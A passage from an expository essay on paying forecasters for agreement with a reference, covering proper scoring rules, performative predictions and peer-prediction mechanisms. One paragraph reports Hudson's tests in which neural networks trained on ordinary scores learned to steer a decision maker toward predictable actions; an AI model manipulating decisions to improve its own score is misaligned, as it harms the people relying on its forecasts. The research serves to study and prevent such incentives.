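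For example, a forecaster who believes 0.60 and reports 0.61 to a reference with a 70% signal gains about 0.0038 from moving the reference and loses about 0.0002 from misreporting. If the forecaster reports 0.601 instead, the gain is about a tenth as large and the loss about a hundredth as large. A better-informed reference lowers M and so reduces the gain, but unless the reference is certain to learn the truth, M stays above zero and the forecaster still gains from some exaggeration.

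The same argument appears in research on forecasts that influence the events they predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, supposes that the true probability of an event moves toward an expert's prediction. For example, a forecast of high inflation can make people buy early, which pushes prices up. The resulting probability is a weighted average of the original probability and the prediction, just as E[r] is a weighted average of p and q. Chan shows that under any strictly proper rule, honesty is not even a local maximum of the expert's expected score unless the original probability is one half. With the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected score at the honest report is the weight on the prediction times ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the first-order benefit above.

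At exactly one half that slope is zero, but a forecaster may still gain by misreporting. The benefit and the loss are both second-order there, and the benefit is larger if M is above one half. For example, a forecaster who thinks both outcomes are equally likely, facing a reference with one 70% signal, would gain about 0.014 by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5.

Fines do not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Chan adds audits with an expected fine that rises smoothly from zero as the prediction moves away from the truth. The expected fine for a tiny lie is then second-order too, so even a very heavy fine leaves some exaggeration profitable, though it makes the most profitable exaggeration smaller. An auditor would also need to find out what the expert really believed, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one.

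Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat the problem more generally. Their standard of honesty is a fixed point, a prediction that matches what the expert believes after making it. In one example, readers of a newspaper's forecast of a bank run decide whether to withdraw their money, and predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases with a single fixed point in which some other prediction scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point. In the reference problem, if M is below 1, the honest belief is the only report that the forecaster expects the reference to match exactly, but it is still not generally the best-paid one.

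Proper scoring rules fail here because the usual proof that they reward honesty assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event being predicted. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, for both the forecaster and the person paying. Most later work makes it without comment. Here the "event" is the reference's answer, which the forecaster can influence if the reference reads the forecaster's report. Unlike a prediction that causes a bank run, a misleading report changes only the reference's opinion, not the outcome.

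### How far the exaggeration can go

A reference who believed any report would be easy to exploit. A forecaster who believes 0.6 could report 0.999 to a reference with a 70% signal and expect the reference to report 0.9987 on average. The expected payment would be about −0.010. As the forecaster's report approaches 1, the expected payment approaches zero, the highest the logarithmic score allows. Even a fairly good signal doesn't prevent this, because ordinary evidence makes little difference to someone who is already almost certain.

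The forecaster can mislead the reference only with a report that the reference finds credible. In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, the reference knows which signals the forecaster might have received, and believes a report only if one of those signals would produce it. They also assume that no signal is strong enough to make anyone almost certain on its own. For example, if a forecaster's possible beliefs are 0.6 and 0.9, the reference won't believe a report of 0.999.

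The forecaster's gain also depends on how the reference treats an impossible report, one that neither signal would produce. Srinivasan and colleagues allow the reference either to ignore such a report or to treat it as an arbitrary signal. A reference who ignores it falls back on the prior, which may suit the forecaster. In the example with a prior of 0.7, the forecaster who believes 0.6 could report 0.686, which is impossible. A reference who ignored this would report 0.686 on average, and the forecaster would earn −0.622 instead of −0.673 for reporting honestly. A sponsor can prevent this by accepting only reports of 0.6 or 0.9.

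### Toward the prior or away from 50%

A forecaster whose report is hidden should shift it toward the prior, where the reference starts. If the report is visible, the forecaster chooses the reference's starting point and prefers one further from 50%. The prior then affects the choice only because it helps determine which beliefs are credible.

The two incentives often push reports in opposite directions. With a prior of 50% and an honest belief of 80%, the best hidden report is 55%, while a visible lie must be above 80% or below 20% to be profitable. But with a prior of 70% and an honest belief of 60%, the best hidden report is 69% and the best visible one is 90%, so both are too high. A sponsor who knows that forecasters have an incentive to misreport therefore can't tell which way to correct a report without also knowing what the reference saw.

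The exaggeration depends on the reference moving toward the report. Chan also studies a case in which extreme predictions undermine themselves, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because everybody expects the candidate to win. In the numerical results for that case, experts do best by predicting a probability closer to 50% than the true one is.

### If the reference expects lies

So far we have assumed that the reference believes every credible report, as the test for a truthful payment requires. The payment fails this test because a forecaster who believes 0.6 gains by reporting 0.9, so honesty is not an equilibrium in the example. But a reference who understands the payment can also calculate this gain, and will stop assuming that a forecaster who reports 0.9 believes it.

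Suppose the reference expects every forecaster to report 0.9, whatever their evidence. The reference then learns nothing from the report and goes back to the prior of 0.7. A forecaster who believes 0.6 no longer gains by lying, because they expect −0.795 from reporting 0.9, less than the −0.673 from an honest report that the reference believes. So lying all the time is not stable either.

Even with only two permitted reports, 0.6 and 0.9, and a reference who always answers honestly, more than one arrangement is stable. In one of them, forecasters with strong evidence report 0.9, and those with weak evidence also report 0.9 about 43% of the time. The reference then treats a report of 0.9 as if it were 0.76. Forecasters with weak evidence now earn the same from lying as from telling the truth, so they have no reason to lie more or less often. The reports still carry some information, but less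 than they would if taken at face value.

In another stable arrangement, the reference does not depend on the reports. Forecasters with weak evidence then expect the reference to be 0.69 on average, and those with strong evidence expect 0.73. Both do better to report 0.6 than 0.9, because the payment for reporting 0.9 falls steeply when the reference is lower. Everyone therefore reports 0.6, so the report carries no information and using it would not improve the reference. Showing that honest reporting fails does not show which of these arrangements would replace it.

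Economists have found a similar variety in models of biased advice. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, model senders such as financial analysts, who want investors to think better of a share than the facts justify. Some investors believe the recommendation, and others understand that analysts exaggerate. In the equilibrium they find, the analyst always exaggerates, but sophisticated investors know by how much and can infer the exact truth, while credulous ones act on a false belief.

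This result relies on there being no highest possible message, so that an analyst with better news can always make a more extravagant claim, but a probability can't go above 1. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) finds that senders who bear a cost for lying almost always inflate their claims, and that some senders with different information send the same top messages, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Neither model fits the forecaster exactly, because the sender in both always wants to push the receiver upward, while a forecaster paid for agreement may want to push the reference either way and also has to stay close to where it ends up.

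## What does the convexity of cross-entropy explain, and what does it not?

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the incentive to mislead to the "strict convexity of negative cross-entropy". A curve is strictly convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies above it. Negative cross-entropy is the payment, which depends on two numbers, the report q and the reference report r. Whether the payment is convex depends on which of the two varies.

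If the forecaster's report stays at 0.8 while r changes, the payment follows a straight line, from −1.609 when r is 0 to −0.223 when r is 1. If r stays fixed while q changes, the payment is concave: it bends downward, with a single peak at q = r. The convex curve appears only when q and r move together and stay equal. The payment is then

G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

This is negative entropy, the payoff here from perfect agreement. Its second derivative, 1/(r(1 − r)), is at least 4, so the function is convex.

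| Probability both people report | Payment to the forecaster | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 1.39 |
| 99% | −0.056 | 4.60 |

The curve is symmetric, so agreeing on 1% pays as well as agreeing on 99%.

### Only one of the two incentives comes from convexity

A forecaster whose report is visible can choose, within limits, the point on this curve where the two reports will meet. A lie can gain at most G(q) − G(p), the difference in height between the false report q and the honest belief p. Convexity therefore explains why a forecaster would want to mislead the reference.

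The convexity of cross-entropy doesn't explain why forecasters hedge toward the prior. They hedge because the payment is linear in the reference report r, so their best report is the expected reference report. Agreeing on a different report would pay more, but a forecaster whose report is hidden can't move the reference there.

Forecasters can have a reason to misreport even when the payment doesn't reward certainty. Suppose the sponsor charges the forecaster the squared distance between q and r, as Karger and colleagues did. The charge is zero whenever q and r agree exactly, whether at 50% or at 99%. But forecasters minimise their expected charge by reporting their expected value of r, so a forecaster who believes 80% and faces a reference with one 70% signal should still report 55%.

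Srinivasan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether convexity explains hedging. When they first mention convexity, they treat hedging separately. Later they name the incentives for certainty and for hedging together, then say that the "core incentive issue" arises from convexity. Their theorems don't depend on that remark, but a sponsor who took it literally might try to remove the reward for certainty and expect the hedging to stop.

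### Would another scoring rule help?

Replacing the logarithmic score with a gentler strictly proper rule is unlikely to help. The reason is a general result that Gneiting and Raftery prove, building on work by McCarthy and Savage. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the forecaster's belief. This function is G, and every strictly proper rule has its own version.

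For a yes/no question, the whole rule can be rebuilt from G. Draw the curve, and then draw the tangent that touches it at the reported probability q. The height of the tangent at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it doesn't. If a reference report replaces the outcome, the payment is the height of the tangent at r:

Payment = G(q) + (r − q)G′(q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. For the logarithmic score, the tangent at 0.8 is the straight line from −1.609 to −0.223 described above.

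The drawing also shows why strictly proper rules need convexity. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, and is scored against the real outcome, their expected score is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so this height is below G(p) unless q equals p. If the curve bent downward somewhere, some tangents would pass above it, and a forecaster could gain by lying even when scored against the real outcome. Strict convexity therefore makes a rule truthful when it is applied to real outcomes, but it also makes some agreements pay more than others.

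Replacing r with its expected value after a visible report, p + M(q − p), gives the gain from a lie under any of these rules:

Gain = M(q − p)G′(q) − [G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)G′(q)]

The part in square brackets is what the lie would cost against a real outcome. With the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The quadratic or Brier score, in Gneiting and Raftery's scaling, pays −2(1 − q)² if the event happens and −2q² if it doesn't, so G(q) is −2q(1 − q). The formula then becomes

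Gain = 2(q − p)[M(2q − 1) − (q − p)]

In the earlier example, a forecaster who believes 0.6 reports 0.9 to a reference with a 70% signal. Here M is 0.936, and the gain is 0.6 × (0.749 − 0.3), or about 0.27. The gain under the logarithmic score was 0.31, but the two rules use different scales. Dividing each gain by the difference between the payments for perfect agreement at certainty and at 50% makes the comparison fairer. The table also includes the spherical score, another rule that Gneiting and Raftery discuss, which is the probability assigned to the actual outcome divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²).

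| Rule | Agreement at 50% | Agreement at 100% | Gain from the lie | Gain as a share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.693 | 0 | 0.306 | 44% |
| Quadratic | −0.500 | 0 | 0.269 | 54% |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 1 | 0.167 | 57% |

By this measure, the two alternatives make the lie more attractive.

Small exaggerations also remain profitable, for the same reason as under the logarithmic score. The benefit of an exaggeration of size d is roughly M × d × G′(p), which shrinks more slowly than the cost as d gets smaller. The only possible exception is a belief at which the slope G′(p) is zero, and a strictly convex curve has at most one such point. A sponsor can choose which belief that is, but forecasters with any other belief can still gain by exaggerating slightly.

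There is an exception when the sponsor knows exactly which beliefs the forecaster might hold. If the only possibilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the sponsor can use G(q) = 2(q − 0.75)², which puts the lowest point of the quadratic curve halfway between them. Agreement at 0.6 then pays the same as agreement at 0.9. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects to lose about 0.012 by reporting 0.9, and one who believes 0.9 expects to lose about 0.028 by reporting 0.6.

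This doesn't extend to three possible beliefs, because a strictly convex curve takes any given value at most twice. Agreeing on one belief must then pay more than agreeing on another, and a forecaster will gain by claiming the better-paid belief if the reference's evidence is weak enough.

### Exponential rules

Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the exaggeration small for yes/no questions, even if we don't know what the forecaster might believe. The slope of these rules grows exponentially as the probability rises. If G(q) is e^(Kq), the curve bends K times as fast as it rises, so a large K makes even a small exaggeration expensive. If M stays at one half whatever the forecaster reports, the best report is 1/K above the honest belief. Setting K to 100 would then limit the exaggeration to one percentage point.

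But then a small misreport would cost a forecaster who believes 60% about 22,000 times as much as one who believes 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They prove that under any rule with the same guarantee, the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

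None of this affects hedging, because the payment is still a straight line in r.

### Paying the same for every agreement

The most direct repair is to subtract G(r), the amount a perfect match with the reference report r would have earned, from the forecaster's usual payment. The forecaster then receives −KL(r‖q), the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two reports match and negative otherwise. Agreement at 99% therefore no longer pays more than agreement at 50%.

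The forecaster who believes 0.6 can still gain by reporting 0.9:

| Forecaster's report | Reference after a favourable signal | Reference after an unfavourable signal | Expected cross-entropy payment | Expected payment after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.778 | 0.391 | −0.673 | −0.079 |
| 0.9 (lie) | 0.955 | 0.794 | −0.367 | −0.034 |

The repair reduces the gain from about 0.31 to about 0.045. Some gain survives because the lie makes the reference easier to predict. After an honest report, the reference's two possible answers are 39 percentage points apart. A reference who already believes 90% moves less in response to the same signal, so after the lie the two answers are only 16 points apart. The forecaster can give only one number and is penalized for missing the answer that comes. The liar's expected loss is 0.034, of which only 0.002 arises because the average answer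 is 0.881 rather than 0.9, and the rest comes from the spread between the answers.

Squared distance has the same weakness when the report is visible, even though its penalty is zero for every perfect match. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.037, while the liar's is 0.007.

The repair works much better when the reference adds almost no information. In the appendix example from Srinivasan and colleagues, where a forecaster who believes 0.49 reports 0.99, it cuts the gain from 0.637 to about 0.00001. The reference nearly matches whatever the forecaster reports, so the forecaster earns almost nothing for any credible report and therefore has almost no reason to look for evidence.

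The example with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9 has a milder version of this problem. A forecaster who skips the research can report the prior of 0.7. Under the cross-entropy payment, doing the research and reporting honestly raises the expected payment by 0.054. After the repair, the increase is only 0.0067. To restore the original reward for research, the sponsor would have to multiply the payments by about eight. That would also raise the gain from lying to about 0.37, more than the 0.31 the repair was meant to remove.

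If the reference report r is hidden, the repair of subtracting G(r) doesn't change what the forecaster chooses to report. The forecaster can't affect r, so the subtraction changes the expected payment by the same amount whatever they report.

### Forecasts that influence events

A closely related problem arises with performative predictions, which are forecasts that affect the events they describe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives the example of a forecaster who finds traffic jams on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster can announce a terrible jam there to send all the drivers to Route B, where traffic is more predictable, and earn a better score. A forecaster who distorts the reference report is likewise choosing a target that is easier to predict.

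Oesterheld and colleagues simulated yes/no forecasts scored with the quadratic rule. Each forecast moved the event's probability a fixed fraction of the way toward the forecast, as in p + M(q − p) with M constant. They measured how far the best-paid forecast was from the resulting probability and from the forecast that would have proved accurate. When M was one half, the largest distances were 25 and 50 percentage points, respectively.

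For a forecast of a bank run, the error that matters most to readers is the forecast's distance from the resulting probability. Above M = 0.5, this error shrinks because the event follows the forecast more closely. That doesn't help a sponsor who uses a reference. The sponsor wants to learn what the forecaster believes, and the forecaster's report may end up very close to the reference's while both are far from that belief.

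*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers a repair similar to the divergence payment. It scores a forecast by its divergence from the whole distribution of outcomes that the forecast produces, instead of from a single outcome. An accurate forecast then has zero divergence, however unpredictable the individual outcomes are. The same method applied to a reference would compare q with the average answer the reference might give. The honest forecaster would expect to lose nothing, and the liar in the example would lose 0.002.

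But the sponsor sees only one answer and doesn't know the average. The proposed solution is to make an unbiased estimate of the divergence from several independent outcomes produced by the same forecast. With the quadratic score and two outcomes, the estimate is the product of the two misses. If a sponsor tried this with two references who have separate 70% signals and each see only the forecaster's report, their answers wouldn't be independent draws, because both signals depend on the same unknown truth. In the example, the honest forecaster would expect a product of 0.0057 and the liar 0.0014, so the liar would still expect a smaller penalty.

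### Making forecasters compete

Another approach sets forecasters against each other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) motivates it with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction for them is exactly 70%, which leaves them without the care and makes deaths as likely as possible. If the hospital instead asked for two forecasts, one with the care and one without, the forecaster would score best by claiming that the care raises the risk above 90%. The hospital would then withhold the care, and nobody would test the false forecast.

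Hudson's remedy is to pay each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's score rises and the increases cancel. The decision maker also needs to stop a single pessimist from blocking a good option, either by acting on the most favourable forecast for each option or by choosing at random which forecaster to believe. Hudson proves that with either method, every equilibrium leads to the best decision, with honest forecasts of its results.

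Hudson is mainly concerned with AI systems that make predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, reports tests on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions, and their forecasts across all the actions became less accurate, but neither happened with networks trained to compete.

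Competition is less reliable when forecasters are scored against a reference instead of the outcome. Suppose two forecasters have the same evidence and both believe 0.6. One reports 0.6 and the other lies and reports 0.9. The reference also has its own signal, which is right 70% of the time. If the reference starts from the liar's report, the liar expects to earn 0.19 at the honest forecaster's expense. If it starts from the average of the two reports, the liar expects to lose 0.08. In Hudson's setting, a forecast can change which action someone takes, but not how likely each result is given that action. A misleading report to a reference changes the number used to judge which forecaster was more accurate.

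Hudson also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and lists relaxing this as future work. But a sponsor usually consults several forecasters because they know different things. If their reports are hidden from the reference, competition doesn't change the incentive to hedge, because a forecaster can't affect a rival's score.

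## How did the original peer-prediction method avoid both incentives?

Miller and colleagues saw that paying for agreement would fail, and they introduced the peer-prediction method as an alternative in *Management Science* in 2005. In their example, an eBay seller has an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer who earned money by agreeing with the next one would not report the bad experience. The peer-prediction method still pays one person according to what another reports, but it gives an honest person no reason to hedge toward the prior or mislead the reference.

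Simple matching also fails in the product example, where good products please 85% of buyers and bad ones 45%. If the sponsor pays a buyer a dollar for matching another buyer's report, a disappointed buyer expects 54 cents for saying "pleased" and 46 cents for telling the truth. Pleased buyers say "pleased" too, so the sponsor gets the same report from everyone.

### How the payment works

The peer-prediction method has three steps:

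1. The buyer tells the sponsor only whether they were pleased or disappointed.
2. The sponsor uses Bayes' rule to work out what this implies about another buyer, the reference. If the buyer says "pleased", the sponsor predicts a 71% chance that the reference was pleased too. If the buyer says "disappointed", the prediction is 54%.
3. The reference reports their own experience, and the sponsor scores the prediction against it with a strictly proper scoring rule, as if the buyer had made the prediction.

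With the logarithmic score, the buyer's payments are:

| Buyer's report | Reference says "pleased" | Reference says "disappointed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pleased" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Disappointed" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A disappointed buyer who thinks the reference has a 54% chance of being pleased expects −0.69 from an honest report and −0.76 from a lie. (Miller and colleagues give −0.75 for the lie because they round the probabilities first.) A pleased buyer expects −0.60 from an honest report and −0.67 from a lie.

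Honesty is the buyer's best strategy because the scoring rule is proper. The disappointed buyer expects the highest score when the sponsor predicts 54%, which happens only if the buyer says "disappointed". The argument works for any strictly proper rule, provided that different experiences lead to different predictions about the reference report. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance, and show that when different types of product please different shares of buyers, it fails only by coincidence.

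The sponsor can also pay people enough to make them try the product. Someone who hasn't tried it does best by reporting "pleased", which gives an expected score of −0.656. Trying it and reporting honestly raises the expected score to −0.632. If trying the product takes a dollar's worth of effort, the sponsor needs to multiply the scores by about 42 to make the effort worthwhile.

These calculations assume that people care only about their average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) finds that under general signal structures no existing mechanism is truthful for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. Miller and colleagues suggest an old remedy: paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who maximizes expected utility will then want the highest average score, whatever their attitude to risk.

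### Why hedging and misleading stop paying

The sponsor's updating removes the incentive to hedge. The disappointed buyer believes there is only a 21% chance that the product is good, but a 54% chance that the reference was pleased. If the sponsor had asked for the chance that the product is good and scored the answer against the reference's experience, the buyer would have reported 54% instead of 21%. Under the peer-prediction method, the buyer reports only "pleased" or "disappointed", and the sponsor then calculates the chance that the reference was pleased. If the disappointed buyer says "pleased" to get closer to the prior, the sponsor predicts 71%, which is further from the buyer's own estimate of 54%. The sponsor can still recover the 21% from an honest report.

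Scoring against the reference's experience removes the incentive to mislead. A buyer's report can change what the reference thinks of the product, but not whether the product pleased the reference. When the sponsor used the reference's opinion as the target, a pleased buyer could gain by claiming to be disappointed. With experience as the target, the same lie lowers the buyer's expected payment from −0.60 to −0.67.

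The sponsor therefore has to ask the reference what they experienced, not how likely they think the product is to be good. Miller and colleagues point out that if raters calculated and reported their own probabilities, the sponsor could not separate the new signal from the other information behind those probabilities, and would have no clean outcome for scoring another rater.

### When buyers report one after another

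In the sequential version, each buyer sees all the earlier reports, and the sponsor scores each buyer against the next. Suppose the first buyer was pleased but claims to be disappointed. If the second buyer is pleased, they will put the probability that the product is good at 0.34, instead of the 0.78 they would have reached after an honest report. But they will still report "pleased", and the first buyer's payment depends on that report, not on the second buyer's probability.

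The second buyer also still has a reason to be honest. After reading the false report, they expect the third buyer to be pleased with probability 0.59 if they were pleased themselves, and 0.48 if they were disappointed. The sponsor has read the same report and calculates the same two probabilities. The false report makes both probabilities wrong, but the sponsor and the second buyer share the error, so an honest report still leads the sponsor to the second buyer's own prediction.

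The last buyer has no successor to be scored against. If that buyer's report is unreliable, the sponsor can't use it to score the previous buyer, whose report then becomes unreliable too, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by having the last few buyers report simultaneously. With ten buyers, for example, the sponsor can score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, keeping all three reports hidden until everyone has answered.

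### What the sponsor has to know

The sponsor can do the updating only if it knows the prior and how often each type of product pleases people. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) identifies two main limitations of the method: the sponsor must know the prior, and some dishonest equilibria pay more than honesty does.

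Suppose buyers all know that 80% of products are good, but the sponsor still thinks it is 50%. A disappointed buyer then believes the reference buyer has a 66% chance of being pleased. The sponsor will predict 71% if the disappointed buyer reports "pleased" and 54% otherwise, and the higher prediction pays better for anyone who believes the chance is above about 63%. The disappointed buyer therefore expects to earn more by reporting "pleased".

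A website with a long history of ratings can estimate the prior by counting how many past products pleased about 10% of their buyers, how many pleased 20%, and so on. Miller and colleagues also suggest letting raters report anything else they know about the prior, preferably before they try the product. The prior is harder to estimate for a question like the effect of a mask mandate, where the sponsor has no large set of similar cases to count.

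Knowing the prior isn't enough if people interpret the same experience differently. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) say they know of no setting in which it is reasonable to assume that everybody updates in the same way. Their mechanism needs the weaker condition that what a person observes raises the probability they give to the matching answer by a larger proportion than the probability they give to any other.

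*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes an earlier payment from Faltings's group that shows why this condition helps. The sponsor divides the reward for agreement by how common the answer is. In the product example, 35% of all reports are "disappointed". A disappointed buyer expects to earn 0.46/0.35, or 1.33, for telling the truth and 0.54/0.65, or 0.82, for saying "pleased". The sponsor needs only the frequencies of past answers to calculate the payment.

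Raters may also know something about the reference. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a grant panel who knows how computer scientists will react to a proposal. If the panel asks only for the economist's own opinion, the economist may distort it so that it better predicts a computer scientist's rating. Prendergast's yes man has the same problem, with a boss in place of the computer scientist. Miller and colleagues say no scoring function can extract only the yes man's own signal. They recommend asking for each kind of information separately, for example by having the economist rate the proposal from each discipline's perspective.

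### When everyone says "pleased"

Honesty is an equilibrium of the peer-prediction method, but there are others. If all other buyers say "pleased" regardless of their experience, a buyer gets −0.34 for saying "pleased" and −0.62 for saying "disappointed". Everybody saying "pleased" is therefore also an equilibrium, and buyers get much more in it than the −0.63 that honest buyers average. They also don't need to try the product.

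Miller and colleagues propose balancing the budget by making each buyer pay another buyer's score. The payments then add up to zero, so the buyers can't all earn more by colluding. But they can't all earn more by being honest either, and lying still takes less effort. The sponsor can also choose the references at random after everyone has reported, or bring in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious.

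*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out every equilibrium for questions with two possible answers, when seeing one answer makes it more likely that others saw the same. There are always between seven and nine. In one example, the share of customers a restaurant satisfies is equally likely to be any value between 40% and 80%. Under a version of the Brier score, honest customers earn about 0.52 on average. They would earn 0.715 if they all claimed to be satisfied, and 0.358 if they all claimed to be dissatisfied. In the other four equilibria, at least some customers choose their answers partly at random.

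Kong and colleagues make honesty the best-paid equilibrium in two steps. They first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on what people saw. For some priors, the resulting rule looks like payment for agreement, with a different prize for each answer. In the product example, a sponsor could pay 1 when both buyers say "disappointed", 0.59 when both say "pleased", and nothing when they disagree. A disappointed buyer then expects 0.46 for telling the truth and 0.32 for lying, while a pleased buyer expects 0.42 and 0.29.

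But buyers could now earn the maximum by always saying "disappointed". The second step is to fine a participant whenever all the *other* participants give the same answer. Nobody can affect their own fine, so the fine doesn't change anyone's best response, but it makes unanimous lying expensive.

The fine works only with enough participants that honest answers are rarely unanimous. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 are enough when the share of people who see one of the answers could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With two participants, it is impossible to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. The sponsor must still know the prior, and the two answers can't be equally likely in advance. If they were, as in the earlier example with a 50% prior and 70% signals, everyone could swap the two answers and earn as much as by telling the truth.

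### Getting the prior from the participants

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Participants answer the question and predict how others will answer. As Lehmann explains, the two replies imply the prior, so the sponsor doesn't need to know it. Suppose the product is bad and 55% of buyers are disappointed. Pleased buyers will have predicted 29% and disappointed buyers 46%, so "disappointed" is more common than either group predicted and gets a positive score. If the product is good, only 15% are disappointed, and the same answer gets a negative score. A disappointed buyer thinks there is a 79% chance that the product is bad, so they expect a better score if they admit they are disappointed. A separate proper score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. The original version guarantees honesty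 only for an infinitely large crowd, but later versions work with a few people.

Differential peer prediction scores how much one person's report helps someone else to predict a third person's. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, explain it with three friends. Alice predicts Bob's answer, sees Chloe's answer, and predicts Bob's again. In one version, Chloe earns more if Alice's second prediction is accurate. If Alice hasn't tried the product herself, she will first give Bob a 65% chance of being pleased and then, if Chloe says "disappointed", a 54% chance. The sponsor calculated this second number in the original method, so Chloe has the same incentive to be honest, but the sponsor no longer needs to know the prior. Misleading Alice would only make her worse at predicting Bob's answer. The mechanism swaps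 Bob's and Chloe's roles at random, so both have a reason to tell the truth.

Schoenebeck and Yu also offer a version that pays Bob for the improvement in Alice's prediction of his answer. They show that the Bayesian truth serum is a special case of this version, with the crowd in Chloe's place. Their version depends on the logarithmic score. In their example with the Brier score, Bob earns 0.088 by always being honest and 0.099 by misreporting one of his signals. In both versions with the logarithmic score, honesty gives the three friends a higher total payment than any other equilibrium, except those in which they only relabel the answers.

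### Many questions and cheap signals

A sponsor with many similar questions can make "always say pleased" unprofitable without knowing the prior. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a mechanism that pays people for agreeing on a question, minus the agreement expected by chance given their answers to other questions. In the product example, honest buyers agree 62.5% of the time. Two people giving the same mix of answers at random would agree 54.5% of the time, so honest buyers earn 0.08 on average. Buyers who always say "pleased" earn nothing, because they always agree and their expected chance agreement is also 100%. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and that people who make no effort to get a signal earn strictly less.

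Gao and colleagues object that this guarantee depends on people having only one signal to report. Students who grade each other's essays can see at a glance how long an essay is and whether it has many grammatical errors. They could all base their grades on length without reading the essays. In the product example, suppose half the products come in blue boxes, and buyers agree to say "pleased" for blue boxes and "disappointed" for the rest. Their reports would always match, while chance agreement would be 50%, so each buyer would earn 0.5 instead of 0.08.

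The sponsor sees only the reports and can't tell whether they describe the products or the boxes. Gao and colleagues prove that any mechanism that doesn't require knowledge of the signals' distribution has this weakness in some settings. Their theorem doesn't cover the original peer-prediction method or the version by Kong and colleagues, because both require that knowledge.

### Checking some of the answers

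Gao and colleagues suggest checking a few of the answers. A teaching assistant grades a random sample of the essays, and the students who graded those essays earn more if their grades match the assistant's. Students receive a fixed reward for grading the other essays. If the assistant checks often enough, honest grading is the best strategy whatever the other students do. For example, if careful grading takes effort worth one point to a student, and earns five more points than lazy grading when the assistant checks, the assistant needs to check just over a fifth of the essays. Gao and colleagues report that such a system worked well in a large class over three years.

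Gao and colleagues prove that, for a large set of mechanisms, adding peer-prediction payments on the unchecked essays does not reduce the number of checks the assistant needs. To make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, these mechanisms need at least as many checks as the fixed reward needs to make honesty the best strategy regardless of what others do. Under both schemes, the checks have to compensate a student for the effort of grading carefully, but with peer prediction they also have to outweigh what students can earn by coordinating on something easier, such as length.

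The comparison includes the cost of checking but not the cost of the rewards. This is reasonable when the rewards are grades or points on a website, but a sponsor who pays in money might prefer to check less often and offer larger prizes. The sponsor also needs questions that somebody can check, which rules out questions about the effect of the mask mandate.

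## How much must the reference know before honesty pays?

Srinivasan and colleagues keep the cross-entropy payment and choose a better-informed reference. Both incentives to misreport depend on M, the weight that ties the expected reference report to the starting belief, and would disappear if M were zero. M doesn't reach zero with ordinary evidence, but it falls as the reference gets more independent signals that the forecaster lacks.

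The general reason is the theorem by Kartik and colleagues that people expect better evidence to bring someone else's belief closer to their own. One body of evidence is better than another if someone who had the first could imitate the second by discarding part of the first or adding noise to it. A reference with eight signals could ignore the eighth, so its evidence is at least as good as it would be with seven, and the extra signal can't raise M. How quickly M falls depends on the signals.

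### From one signal to twenty

We can rework the two main examples with a reference who has several signals, each right 70% of the time and independent given the outcome. In the hidden example, the prior is 50% and the forecaster believes 80%. In the visible example, the prior is 70% and the forecaster's evidence leads them to believe either 60% or 90%. A forecaster who believes 60% considers reporting 90%.

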